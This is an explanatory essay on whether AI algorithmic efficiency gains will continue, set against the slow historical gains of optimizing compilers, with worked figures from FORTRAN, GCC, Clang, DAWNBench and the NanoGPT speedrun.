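# Can the efficiency gains of early software be extrapolated to AI algorithms?

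## What it means to extrapolate an efficiency trend

AI algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It comes from better network designs and training procedures, and most published estimates also count the effect of better data. Many AI forecasts assume that this decline will continue at about its recent pace. Sceptics point to the history of compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions a processor can run. Proebsting's law, a rule of thumb, holds that better compilers double the speed of typical programs only once every 18 years. Sceptics worry that a field can improve quickly while it is young and slowly from then on.

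The assumed rate of improvement matters because it compounds. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 59,000. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, of when developers would have enough computation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. Her central date fell in the 2050s, and Tom Davidson's 2023 update moved it to 2043. Both assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the actual figure near 200% a year and treats the gap as the main reason the forecast dates were too late. Correcting that number and a few others in Davidson's model gives 2030.

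### Efficiency with the result held fixed

An efficiency gain is the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed result falls, with hardware held constant. Sorting a list is the easy case because every correct program produces the same sorted list, and the list's length, n, measures how hard the task is. Even then, the gain from quicksort, a standard method, depends on n. A naive method needs on the order of n² operations, while quicksort needs about n log n on average. For a thousand items, that is roughly a million operations against ten thousand, a gain of about 100. For a million items, the gain is about 50,000.

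Efficiency is harder to measure for neural networks, because training one yields an approximate answer and the difficulty of the task has no obvious unit. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, therefore compared networks at a fixed level of performance. They used the score of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs in a test collection named ImageNet. They trained newer networks only until each matched that score, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, that each one used. The total FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet.

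The measured gain is sensitive to the accuracy chosen as the target. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and took the remaining 28 to gain another 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold.

Unlike dollar cost, a FLOP count also excludes the effects of hardware. Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to reach a somewhat higher ImageNet score had fallen by a factor of 10, whereas entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost of reaching the same score by a factor of 184. The dollar figure partly reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip.

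### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Many improvements raise a model's test score without changing its training compute, which makes them hard to compare with savings in FLOP. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert these score gains into compute terms. When a new method scores higher than an old one with the same training compute C, they estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

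Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute and scores 60 on a test. A new method raises the score to 70 with the same compute. The old method would have needed 500 units to reach 70, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen base year. If the lab then buys more chips and trains with 300 units, its effective compute is 300 × 5 = 1,500, equivalent to 1,500 units with the old method. OpenAI compared this to adjusting for inflation when it announced Hernandez and Brown's results. A FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so adding FLOPs from different years without adjustment is misleading. Hernandez and Brown calculated that between 2012 and 2018, the training compute of the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency, on the AlexNet measure, grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5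 million-fold.

The factor of 25 came from networks matching an old and modest score, and the factor of 300,000 from the largest training runs of the day. Multiplying them is sound only if a gain measured on the small task also holds on the big one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes this assumption as parallel lines: on a plot of capability against training compute, each innovation shifts the whole line sideways by the same factor at every point. If the lines have different slopes, no single factor relates them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, much as the gain from quicksort is a function of n. The paper adds that the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method against which the new one is measured. The same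 series of models can show exponential progress against one reference algorithm and none against another.

Measurements that hold performance fixed also miss some of the progress forecasters care about. They record catch-up progress, the fall in training compute needed to match something an earlier model has already done, but leave out the advances that made the feat possible. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is large, because simply scaling up an older game-playing program to the level of AlphaGo, the system that beat top human Go players, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. They therefore think their figures probably understate progress at the frontier.

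### From a total to a yearly rate

Published estimates of efficiency gains come as total factors, yearly factors, percentages or doubling times, so comparing them requires conversion. If efficiency grows by a total factor F over t years, the yearly factor is F^(1/t). If it doubles every T months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/T). The doubling time of efficiency is also the halving time of the compute required. Percentages are easy to misread. A gain of 200% a year means a yearly factor of 3, and a 30% cut in required compute means an efficiency factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which is a gain of about 43%.

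Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 over seven years equals a factor of 1.72 a year, or a doubling about every 15 months. They report 16 months, perhaps because, as Cotra describes it, their figure comes from a curve fitted through six models, and such a curve need not pass exactly through the first and last. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate a doubling about every 8 months in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

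| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Gain after ten years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 1.04 | 1.5 | Proebsting's law, compilers |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 32 | Moore's law, transistor density |
| 16 months | 1.68 | about 180 | Hernandez and Brown, image classification |
| 8 months | 2.83 | about 33,000 | Ho and colleagues, language models |

In the ten-year column, small differences in doubling time produce very different gains. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for their doubling time. Over a decade, the slow end of that interval yields a gain of about 380-fold and the fast end about 17 million-fold. Even a forecaster who fully accepts their estimate and assumes the rate never changes would have very little idea how large the gain will be.

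### What "the trend will continue" can mean

Hernandez and Brown declined to say whether their trend would last because they thought a credible forecast would be a large project of its own. Anyone who extrapolates the trend has to decide what to assume will stay the same.

The boldest way to extrapolate an efficiency trend is to assume that efficiency keeps growing by the same factor each year. If it has been doubling every year, it would then grow 1,024-fold over the next ten years.

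A weaker reading is that gains continue but take longer to arrive. Suppose the next doubling in efficiency takes one year, and each later doubling takes a year longer than the one before. After ten years, efficiency has grown 16-fold. In this example it never hits a ceiling (the most efficiency that can be gained while some stated part of the system, such as the program or the hardware, stays fixed). Yet a forecast that assumed efficiency would double every year would predict a 1,024-fold gain, which is 64 times too high. People who say that AI efficiency "will keep improving" and people who say that it "will slow down" may both have this case in mind, and may not disagree.

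An efficiency trend can also be extrapolated by research effort instead of time, on the assumption that the returns to effort stay the same. The usual rule, which Epoch AI sets out, is that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, where r stands for the returns to research effort. If r = 1 and a field's cumulative effort has been doubling every year, its efficiency has been doubling every year too. As long as effort keeps growing at that pace, the result over ten years is the same 1,024-fold gain. But if funders freeze annual spending at its latest level, growth slows. Half of all the work ever done in the field was done in the last year, so each further year adds half of the present total. After ten years, cumulative effort and efficiency are both six times what they were, even though research has not become any harder.

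These readings roughly match the curves that technology forecasters already use. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, sorts growth curves into exponential laws, S-shaped curves and experience curves. The first two plot performance against time, while experience curves plot it against accumulated production.

A measured rate alone is not evidence for one reading over another. Ho and colleagues, for instance, fit an equation that assumes a constant exponential rate, so their figure of 8 months is the best-fitting constant rate for 2012 to 2023. They also tested variants in which the relation between scale and performance changes over time, and those fitted the data nearly as well.

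### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

A ceiling on efficiency is often not visible in the data until late in the trend. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, follows the equation dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K), where N is the quantity that grows, g its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While N is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the equation is approximately dN/dt = gN, which describes exponential growth.

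*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) uses the logistic curve to describe how power technologies spread, and illustrates it with a growth rate of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100. If this curve and an exponential with the same growth rate both start at 1, they reach 2.67 and 2.72 after 10 time steps, 6.9 and 7.4 after 20, and 80 and 403 after 60. An observer at step 20 whose measurements were off by about 10% could not tell the curves apart. The observer also could not estimate the ceiling, because raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes the value at step 20 by only about 6%. Measurements of AI efficiency have errors considerably larger than 10%.

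Fitting an S-curve to the early points does not solve the problem. A fitting program always returns a ceiling, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that if the data contain no information about the ceiling, the choice of curve produces "spurious certainty". The estimated ceiling also tends to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting practice, fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse, so the survey advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling.

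A recent dispute over AI capabilities, which raises the same statistical problem as efficiency, went much as these warnings would suggest. The research organisation METR reported that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that the data do not support an exponential and proposed an S-shaped curve as an alternative. The next model released departed from that curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. One model can cast doubt on a particular fitted ceiling, but it cannot rule out a higher one.

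The curve alone can't show whether the trend will continue, so the debate is about what produces the gains, and there are three main views. The first is that AI gains will slow as the gains from compilers did, because improvements to a given setup run out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models revised in February 2026, argues this about tuning software to particular hardware. The second is that fast gains can last for decades. Hernandez and Brown thought Katja Grace's 2013 survey of areas such as chess, Go and logic solvers suggested this. The third is that the pace depends on how much research effort and computing power go in, which is how the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues explain the long run of Moore's law.

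## How much compilers improved, and when

Sceptics who expect AI gains to slow down, as compiler gains did, assume that compilers once improved quickly and now improve slowly. The evidence that they now improve slowly is good. It is much harder to establish that they once improved quickly, because the figure sceptics usually cite is an average over several decades.

### What an optimizing compiler does

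A processor can carry out only simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A basic compiler translates a program into these instructions one statement at a time. An optimizing compiler analyses how the statements fit together before it writes the final instructions. It removes repeated or unnecessary work, replaces slow operations with faster ones, and decides which values to keep in registers, the few storage slots the processor can reach fastest.

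Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, illustrated the first FORTRAN compiler with the formula for a root of a quadratic equation. In modern spelling, with two asterisks for "to the power of", the programmer writes:

```
root = (-(B/2) + sqrt((B/2)**2 - A*C)) / A
```

A literal translation halves B twice and calls a general routine for powers to square the result. The FORTRAN compiler halved B once and squared it with a single multiplication, as if the programmer had written:

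```
t = B/2
root = (-t + sqrt(t*t - A*C)) / A
```

The compiler can make this change because B keeps the same value throughout the line, so both versions give the same root whatever numbers the program receives. If the exponent had been 2.01, multiplying t by itself would have given a wrong answer, and the compiler would have had to call the slow routine. Programmers rarely read the instructions a compiler produces, so they have to be able to trust that the faster program still computes what they wrote.

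Larger savings come from loops, because a saving inside a loop recurs on every pass. Suppose a program works along one row of a table that the computer stores column by column, with 20 numbers in each column. The obvious way to find each entry is to multiply the column number by 20 and add the row number. But successive entries in a row are 20 places apart, so the compiler can add 20 each time instead of multiplying. This works only if the column number rises by one each time. In *FORTRAN*, Backus and Heising (1964) describe a loop that changes the column number by an amount that depends on another variable. To use the shortcut there, the compiler would have had to trace that variable through the loop and look up how the amount was calculated. The FORTRAN team decided not to attempt this, so their compiler used the shortcut only for variables controlled by a DO statement, the language's construct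 for loops, and otherwise calculated each position from scratch.

An optimizer also can infer little about what a program is meant to do. *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor*, a page of blog posts about measuring computer performance, reports a test with 27 ways of writing a small calculation that triples n and adds one if n is odd, and doubles n otherwise. A perfect optimizer would have turned all 27 into the same instructions, but GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, each produced four different versions. A compiler that can miss that two lines of arithmetic are equivalent will not replace a slow sorting method with a fast one, so gains from redesigning algorithms are separate from gains from better compilers.

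### The first FORTRAN compiler

In the early 1950s nearly all programmers wrote machine instructions by hand, or in a notation that mapped closely onto them. More convenient systems existed, but *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) reports that they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. John Backus led the FORTRAN project at IBM and had written one of those slow systems.

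Most of the slowness came from floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers. Many computers of the time had no circuits for it and relied on subroutines, which took up so much of the running time that inefficient code elsewhere made little difference. IBM's 704, announced in 1954, had the circuits and did floating-point operations ten times faster, so inefficient compiled code would noticeably slow a program down.

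In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus recalls that almost all programmers thought no automatic system could produce code even comparable to their own. His team nevertheless told customers in 1954 that FORTRAN programs would run in about the same time as hand-written ones, a promise he later called one "more of faith than of knowledge". He believed that users might well reject FORTRAN if, in its first months, it produced ordinary scientific programs that ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

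The team therefore treated the language as the easy part and put its effort into the optimizer. The 704 had only three index registers, which programs used to step through tables. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary machine with an unlimited number of index registers. It then simulated the program's flow to estimate how often each part would run, and assigned the three real registers to limit transfers to and from memory. Backus says that this assignment method, which Sheldon Best developed, appeared to be optimal in practice. The compiler reached customers in April 1957, after about 18 person-years of work.

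The surviving accounts contain no timed comparison with hand-written code, so it is hard to tell whether the FORTRAN compiler met its aim. The 1957 paper describes a single job, in which a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and would not have made it appreciably faster. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that users had found FORTRAN programs to run about as fast as hand-written ones, but he gave no timings. By 1964 Backus and Heising were making this claim on the condition that the programmer wrote loops with DO statements.

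Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at the General Motors Research Laboratories, reported in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN cut programming effort there by a factor of 5 to 10 and the overall cost of a typical job by a factor of 2.5. He is the only outside user in this record who took measurements, and he did not measure running speed.

The claim that compiled code matched hand-written code comes mainly from the people who built the FORTRAN compiler. It is still fairly credible, because programmers who had refused to believe that compiled code could be efficient adopted FORTRAN quickly. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for some 60 computer installations. The programmers would probably not have switched so fast if their programs had slowed to half speed.

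Compilers improved unevenly after 1957. Backus says that no compiler equalled the original FORTRAN compiler's treatment of loops and tables until the middle and late 1960s. The first compiler for FORTRAN IV, a later version of the language, even produced worse code than the one for FORTRAN II, because its developers wanted it to compile quickly as well as optimize. Optimization could greatly slow compilation. Backus and Heising recall that the original compiler took 20 minutes to translate one large program and spent 10 of them working out the best use of the index registers, although the program did not use any.

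### Proebsting's law and Scott's test

Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, proposed his law in 1998. In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) explains that the derivation starts by comparing the running times of benchmark programs compiled with the optimizer on and with it off. Proebsting assumed that optimized programs would run about four times faster and that compiler research had been going on for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, or one every 18 years.

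The law is partly a joke. Scott notes that the numbers 4 and 36 were picked to give 18 years, to match the 18 months of Moore's law. Proebsting's serious point was that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive than by making their programs faster.

Scott then ran the experiment on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. He used SPEC95, a standard set of benchmarks. One group of its programs works mainly with whole numbers (integer programs), and the other consists of scientific programs that rely on floating-point arithmetic. He timed the unoptimized versions himself. For the optimized versions, he used the manufacturer's best published scores for a nearly identical machine, assuming that a company selling computers would find the compiler settings that gave the best results.

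The eight integer programs ran 3.3 times faster on average with optimization, a little less than Proebsting had assumed, with individual speedups from 2.4 to 5.0. The nine floating-point programs ran 8.1 times faster on average, but two that ran about 17 times faster raised that figure, and the median was 5.9. Scott dates the start of research on optimizing compilers to 1955, and calculates that the speedups since then amount to about 2.8% a year for integer programs and 4.9% for floating-point ones. He puts the improvement from hardware at 60% a year.

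For the floating-point programs, Scott made the unoptimized runs with the free GNU Fortran compiler but took the optimized scores from the manufacturer, so the ratio of 8.1 may be inflated by a difference in quality between the two compilers. The integer ratio of 3.3 probably understates the improvement over a naive translation, because even with optimization off, the manufacturer's C compiler improved short sequences of instructions and chose the more efficient of alternative instructions. Scott replies that these techniques were already known by the mid-1960s.

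The larger problem is timing. A comparison with the optimizer on and off measures the total gain from everything compiler researchers had found by the day of the test, but not when they found it. Scott would have measured the same 3.3 if the whole gain had come by 1960 or if most of it had come in the 1990s. The figure of 2.8% a year comes from spreading the total evenly over 45 years. Moving the starting point to the mid-1960s, as Scott also allows, raises the annual rate to 3.6% for the same total gain.

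A good part of the total improvement may have come early, since the 1957 FORTRAN compiler already eliminated repeated calculations, streamlined loops and managed registers well. However, there seems to be no record of anyone running FORTRAN programs on a 704 with those steps switched off, which would have shown how much they helped.

### Old compilers against new ones

Measuring the rate of progress in a particular period requires compiling the same program with an older and a newer compiler and running both versions on the same machine. Vladimir Makarow did this with nine releases of GCC from between 2003 and 2010, using SPEC2000, a later edition of the benchmarks Scott used. *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor* analyses his results. The integer programs became about 0.6% faster with each release when compiled as 32-bit code and 1.4% faster as 64-bit code. Over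 all nine releases, a file-compression program gained 2%, a chip-design program 5%, and GCC itself, one of the benchmarks, 11%.

The releases came roughly a year apart, so at these rates performance would take between 50 and 115 years to double. The one exception was floating-point programs written in C and compiled as 32-bit code, which gained 12% per release, but with a large margin of error. The same programs gained only 1.4% as 64-bit code.

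These results confirm that progress was slow, but they do not show it slowing down. The analysis fits a straight line through the releases, which has the same slope throughout, and the post justifies this by noting that no other pattern stands out in the data. The post also supposes that a compiler's developers add the most valuable optimizations in its first few years and that later ones matter less and less. Makarow's data cannot test this disputed premise, because they begin when GCC was already about 16 years old.

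In *On Proebsting's Law*, a blog post that shares its title with Scott's paper, the programmer Arseny Kapoulkine (2022) compared the Clang compiler's releases from April 2010 (LLVM 2.7) and August 2020 (LLVM 11). He compiled his own library for processing 3D models with both versions and timed it on one machine. Of the twelve algorithms he tested at the usual optimization setting, ten ran faster with the new compiler and two ran up to 5% slower. The typical gain across the twelve was about 13%, whereas Proebsting's law would have predicted about 50%. The new compiler also took more than twice as long to compile the code.

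Kapoulkine suggested rewriting the law to say that compilers double computing power every 50 years, "And The Interval Keeps Growing". His timings support the 50-year figure for this library, though if anything it is a little generous. They don't show that the interval is growing, because two compilers give only one average rate, and detecting a change would take at least a third. He said that he had spent one evening on the test and that readers should not make too much of it.

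Kapoulkine's result prompted a reply with a very different number. In *Racket performance improvement over 17 years*, samth (2021) ran a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, in two versions of the Racket programming language. On the same machine, the January 2004 version took 18.6 seconds and the February 2021 version took 1.2 seconds, a 15.7-fold gain, or a doubling every 4.3 years.

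This is one program, so it cannot represent compilers in general. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that compilers improve fast when young and slowly afterward, since the gain came decades after researchers had worked out the main optimizations. The likely reason is that the old Racket was far from what the machine could do. Its developers had since rebuilt the system around Chez Scheme, an existing compiler for a closely related language, and samth says the speedup would have been impossible without changes on that scale. They were catching up with techniques that others already had. Kapoulkine's C++ code was much closer to the machine's limits from the start.

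| Comparison | Period | What changed | Gain in speed | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, integer programs | 1955–2000 | Optimizer off, then on | 3.3-fold | about 26 years |
| Scott, floating-point programs | 1955–2000 | Optimizer off, then on | 8.1-fold | about 15 years |
| GCC, integer programs | 2003–2010 | Nine releases | 0.6% to 1.4% per release | about 50 to 115 years |
| Kapoulkine, Clang | 2010–2020 | Two releases | typically 13% | about 60 years |
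| samth, Racket | 2004–2021 | Two versions, rebuilt in between | 15.7-fold | 4.3 years |

### Whether the tests are unfair to compilers

All of these comparisons measure the speed of programs that an older compiler could already handle, and some compiler researchers think this misses most of what their field has done. Better optimizers let people write in a more convenient style without making their programs slower. Scott cites Bill Pugh, another researcher, who argued that work on optimization remains worthwhile when it makes high-level language features efficient enough to use. On this view, programmers have taken much of the benefit as convenience, which tests on old code can't detect.

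The Racket test illustrates how much this can matter. To run his program on the 2004 version, samth had to remove every feature Racket had gained since. A version that used the newer features drew the same picture in a quarter of a second, more than 70 times faster than the 2004 result. Another version that split the work across the machine's six cores was nearly 150 times faster, although much of the additional speedup came from using more hardware at once.

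This objection matters for the comparison with AI because the two fields measure progress differently. Hernandez and Brown held only the test score fixed. Scott, Makarow and Kapoulkine also held the text of the program fixed, which is like measuring how much faster AlexNet itself would train with newer software. By the AI rule, Racket's gain is the larger figure of 70, since only the picture has to stay the same. Compiler figures are therefore lower than AI figures partly because the compiler test is stricter.

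A second complaint is that hardware has taken over some of the compiler's work. Modern processors rearrange instructions as they run and predict which way a program will branch, so careful planning by the compiler gains less than it would have on an older chip. Tests on recent machines may therefore understate compiler progress, though none shows by how much. Hardware also deserves some of the credit given to early compilers. FORTRAN looked so good next to its predecessors partly because the 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, which removed the main thing that had made the older systems slow.

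The measured improvement also depends on how carefully the test program was written. Kapoulkine had spent a long time tuning his library by hand, which leaves an optimizer less to improve. Readers raised this under the first version of his post, *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?* (zeux, 2021). One of them, Anton Ertl, had compared GCC releases from 1997 and 2015 on several versions of one program, each more carefully tuned than the last. The newer release produced much faster code for the three least tuned versions and barely faster code for the others. Ertl did not think the gains on less tuned code vindicated compilers, because people usually do tune code when its speed matters. His results also show that progress can be uneven. On the two least tuned versions, code from a 2014 release of Clang ran at half the speed of code from the 1997 GCC.

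A related weakness of the SPEC benchmarks is that compiler developers have targeted them for years, so they may have made the easy gains on those programs long before 2003. The standard settings also leave many of GCC's optimizations off. In the 2010 release, the setting that most of these tests use turned on 91 of 174. A test on ordinary, untuned software with every optimization on would probably show faster recent progress than 1% a year, but progress would have to be much faster to change the conclusion.

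### Whether compilers ever improved quickly

Compiler improvement probably slowed. Scott's integer programs imply gains of a little under 3% a year between 1955 and 2000, while the GCC and Clang tests suggest about 1% a year after 2003. Differences in the programs, processors and methods used may explain some of the gap.

If the gains came gradually, however, even the early pace was modest. Suppose progress had already slowed to 1% a year by 1980. Compilers would then have gained about 22% between 1980 and 2000, which leaves a factor of 2.7 for the 25 years before 1980. That is about 4% a year, or a doubling every 17 years.

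The history of FORTRAN suggests that the gains were more abrupt. Backus wrote in 1958 that older systems had in many cases run programs at between a tenth and half of the machine's speed, while systems from the previous eighteen months ran them at between half and nearly full speed. By his account, one project closed most of the gap with hand-written code in under three years, and then nobody did better for about a decade. That would be a fast early period of a kind, but the evidence is mostly the recollection of Backus, who led the project, and some of the improvement was due to the computer, the IBM 704.

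On either account, the total gain was small by the standards of AI. Scott's factor of 3.3 for integer programs is fewer than two doublings, and his 8.1 for floating-point programs is about three. Going from a tenth of the speed of hand-written code to parity, the most generous reading of what FORTRAN achieved, is a little over three. In AI, Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings in seven years. Someone forecasting compiler performance in 1965 would have had one large jump and several flat years to extrapolate from, rather than a long run of rapid doublings.

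## The case that AI efficiency gains will slow down

People who expect AI efficiency gains to slow can argue, without relying on the compiler analogy, that researchers make the easiest improvements first and that some kinds of improvement have a fixed limit. Two public contests to train the same kind of model faster or more cheaply provide a test of both arguments.

### The easiest improvements come first

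Researchers normally begin with the improvements that promise the most gain for the least work. Suppose the first improvement doubles efficiency, the next yields half a doubling, the one after that a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches two doublings, so efficiency always grows less than fourfold. If the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of a doubling, there is no ceiling, but progress still becomes very slow. Ten such improvements raise efficiency 7.6-fold, and a hundred raise it only 36-fold.

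Early gains look even larger when the first version was poorly set up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that tuning such a training setup might make it 20 times faster, while someone who started measuring many months later might see a further gain of only about 3 times. Both numbers are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. Extrapolating from the early gains would treat one-time fixes to a poor setup as a continuing trend.

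The argument assumes that the list of possible improvements stays roughly the same. If other people keep adding to it, some of the new improvements may be easy to make, and progress need not slow.

### Gains that have a ceiling

A chip reaches its peak speed only if it never has to wait for data. Suppose a training run uses a chip at 40% of its peak. Perfect code would raise that to 100%, so better code can speed up the run by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. If engineers remove half of the remaining waste each year, the chip runs at 70%, then 85%, then 92.5%, and the yearly gain shrinks from 75% to 21% to 9%. Extrapolating the first year's gain for a decade would give a 270-fold improvement, far above the 2.5-fold limit.

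Byrnes bases his case on limits of this kind. He uses "optimizations" to mean improvements that suit a particular set of chips and a particular training setup, such as dividing the work among many chips more effectively or using less precise numbers. A number that takes up 16 bits of memory can shrink to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, but no further.

Byrnes does not expect engineers to run out of work, because the setup keeps changing. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak and then buys twice as many. The chips now spend more time waiting for each other, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers get it back to 60%. They have made the code 1.5 times more efficient, yet the company trains only twice as fast as before, which is what doubling the chips should have achieved. A forecaster who multiplies a factor of 2 for chips by 1.5 for software will get a speedup of 3 instead of 2.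 Byrnes suspects that at least one prominent industry estimate of AI algorithmic progress contains this sort of double counting.

This argument is weaker against the trends measured by Hernandez and Brown and by Ho and colleagues. Both teams counted FLOP, and code that keeps a chip busier performs the same FLOP in less time. The trends could therefore continue even if utilization never improved again. To predict that they will stop, a sceptic needs a reason to think that the number of operations has a lower limit and that today's methods are close to it.

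### Growth spurts

A limit on one part of a system can also stall progress in the whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training method with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes each use 50 units of compute. A tenfold improvement in the second process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. A further tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, a gain of only 9%. The total can't fall below 50 until someone improves the first process. In general, a 1% improvement in one process raises overall efficiency by 1% times that process's share of total compute. In this example, the second process's share drops from 50% to 9% and then to 1%.

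Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. The term describes a period when AI systems do part of the research and are much better at some parts than others. They expect AI to help most with work where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with network design, where testing can take a lot of resources.

A spurt can also end because the improving component reaches its limit. Their example is kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chip. If kernels are at 50% efficiency, they can only get twice as good. But they add that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. In the model, progress stalls for good only if nobody can improve the part that has become the bottleneck. Human researchers can at least work on it, and AI systems may later learn to help.

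### DAWNBench

Stanford's DAWN research project launched the DAWNBench contest in 2017. Entrants trained an image classifier until its five best guesses included the right label for 93% of ImageNet's test photographs. The organizers ranked entries by training time and, separately, by the cost of renting the machines.

Stanford's original entry cost $1,112.64, according to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*. The final rankings, in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, show that an entry from Google brought the cost down to $12.60 in September 2018. Nobody beat that until March 2020, when a team at Alibaba did it for $7.43. Both of these entries trained ResNet-50, a widely used network design. (Hernandez and Brown's 184-fold fall in dollar cost appears to describe the same contest, measured from a more expensive starting entry.)

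Stanford's other original entries date from October 2017. If the ImageNet entry does too, the cost halved every 1.7 months until September 2018, then fell at a rate of one halving every 24 months. Even if the entry were a year older, the early halving time would be only 3.6 months, so the slowdown does not depend on the exact date.

Much of the early drop had little to do with algorithms. DAWNBench let entrants choose their hardware, and Google set its record using its TPU, a chip built for neural networks. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examined the best entry on CIFAR10, a smaller image collection, and found that high performance required suitable chips as well as better software and changes to the training procedure.

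The records for training time come closer to a test on fixed hardware. In September 2018, the fastest ResNet-50 run on 128 of Nvidia's V100 chips took 18 minutes 6 seconds. By May 2019, Huawei had cut this to 2 minutes 43 seconds on the same number of V100s, a halving time of about 3 months. Alibaba set the final record of 2 minutes 38 seconds in March 2020 with 16 rented machines, an improvement of 3% in ten months. That rate is equivalent to about one halving every 18 years, the same pace as Proebsting's law.

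These figures look very much like progress reaching a limit, but the contest was also winding down. The organizers had helped create a successor, MLPerf, and stopped taking entries in March 2020, so some of the strongest teams may already have moved on. Entrants also still had new ideas for CIFAR10, where the best time with eight V100s fell from 45 seconds to 10 between May and December 2019.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

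The NanoGPT speedrun is a stricter test than DAWNBench. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. They can change the network, the training procedure and the code, but not the chips, the text or the target.

The NanoGPT speedrun contest started from a 45-minute training run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in May 2024. Nine days later a contestant had cut the time to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and by adding a known method for representing word order. By late January 2025 the record was 2.93 minutes, according to the list of records in Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the next half a year or so, when the record hardly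 changed before starting to fall again in July. METR's (2026) review of the first 77 records gives the time in March 2026 as 1.43 minutes.

In May 2026 three Yale students reported a record of 81.2 seconds, which one of them describes in the blog post *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). In June a social media post by Wang (2026) credited the group Recursive SI with 77.34 seconds, but that claim is unconfirmed and is not in the table.

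| Contest | Period | Change in record | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench, cost | Oct 2017 (probable) to Sep 2018 | $1,112.64 to $12.60 | 1.7 months |
| DAWNBench, cost | Sep 2018 to Mar 2020 | $12.60 to $7.43 | 24 months |
| DAWNBench, time | Sep 2018 to May 2019 | 18 min 6 s to 2 min 43 s | 3 months |
| DAWNBench, time | May 2019 to Mar 2020 | 2 min 43 s to 2 min 38 s | about 18 years |
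| NanoGPT | May 2024 to Jan 2025 | 45 min to 2.93 min | 2 months |
| NanoGPT | Feb to Jul 2025 | about 3 min throughout | almost no progress |
| NanoGPT | Jul 2025 to Mar 2026 | about 3 min to 1.43 min | 7 to 8 months |
| NanoGPT | Mar to May 2026 | 85.6 s to 81.2 s | about 2 years |

Progress on the speedrun also slowed, though unevenly. An S-curve fitted to the records in June 2025 would probably have levelled off just under three minutes, but contestants then more than halved the time. The last row of the table covers only two months, so it is weak evidence that a new plateau has begun.

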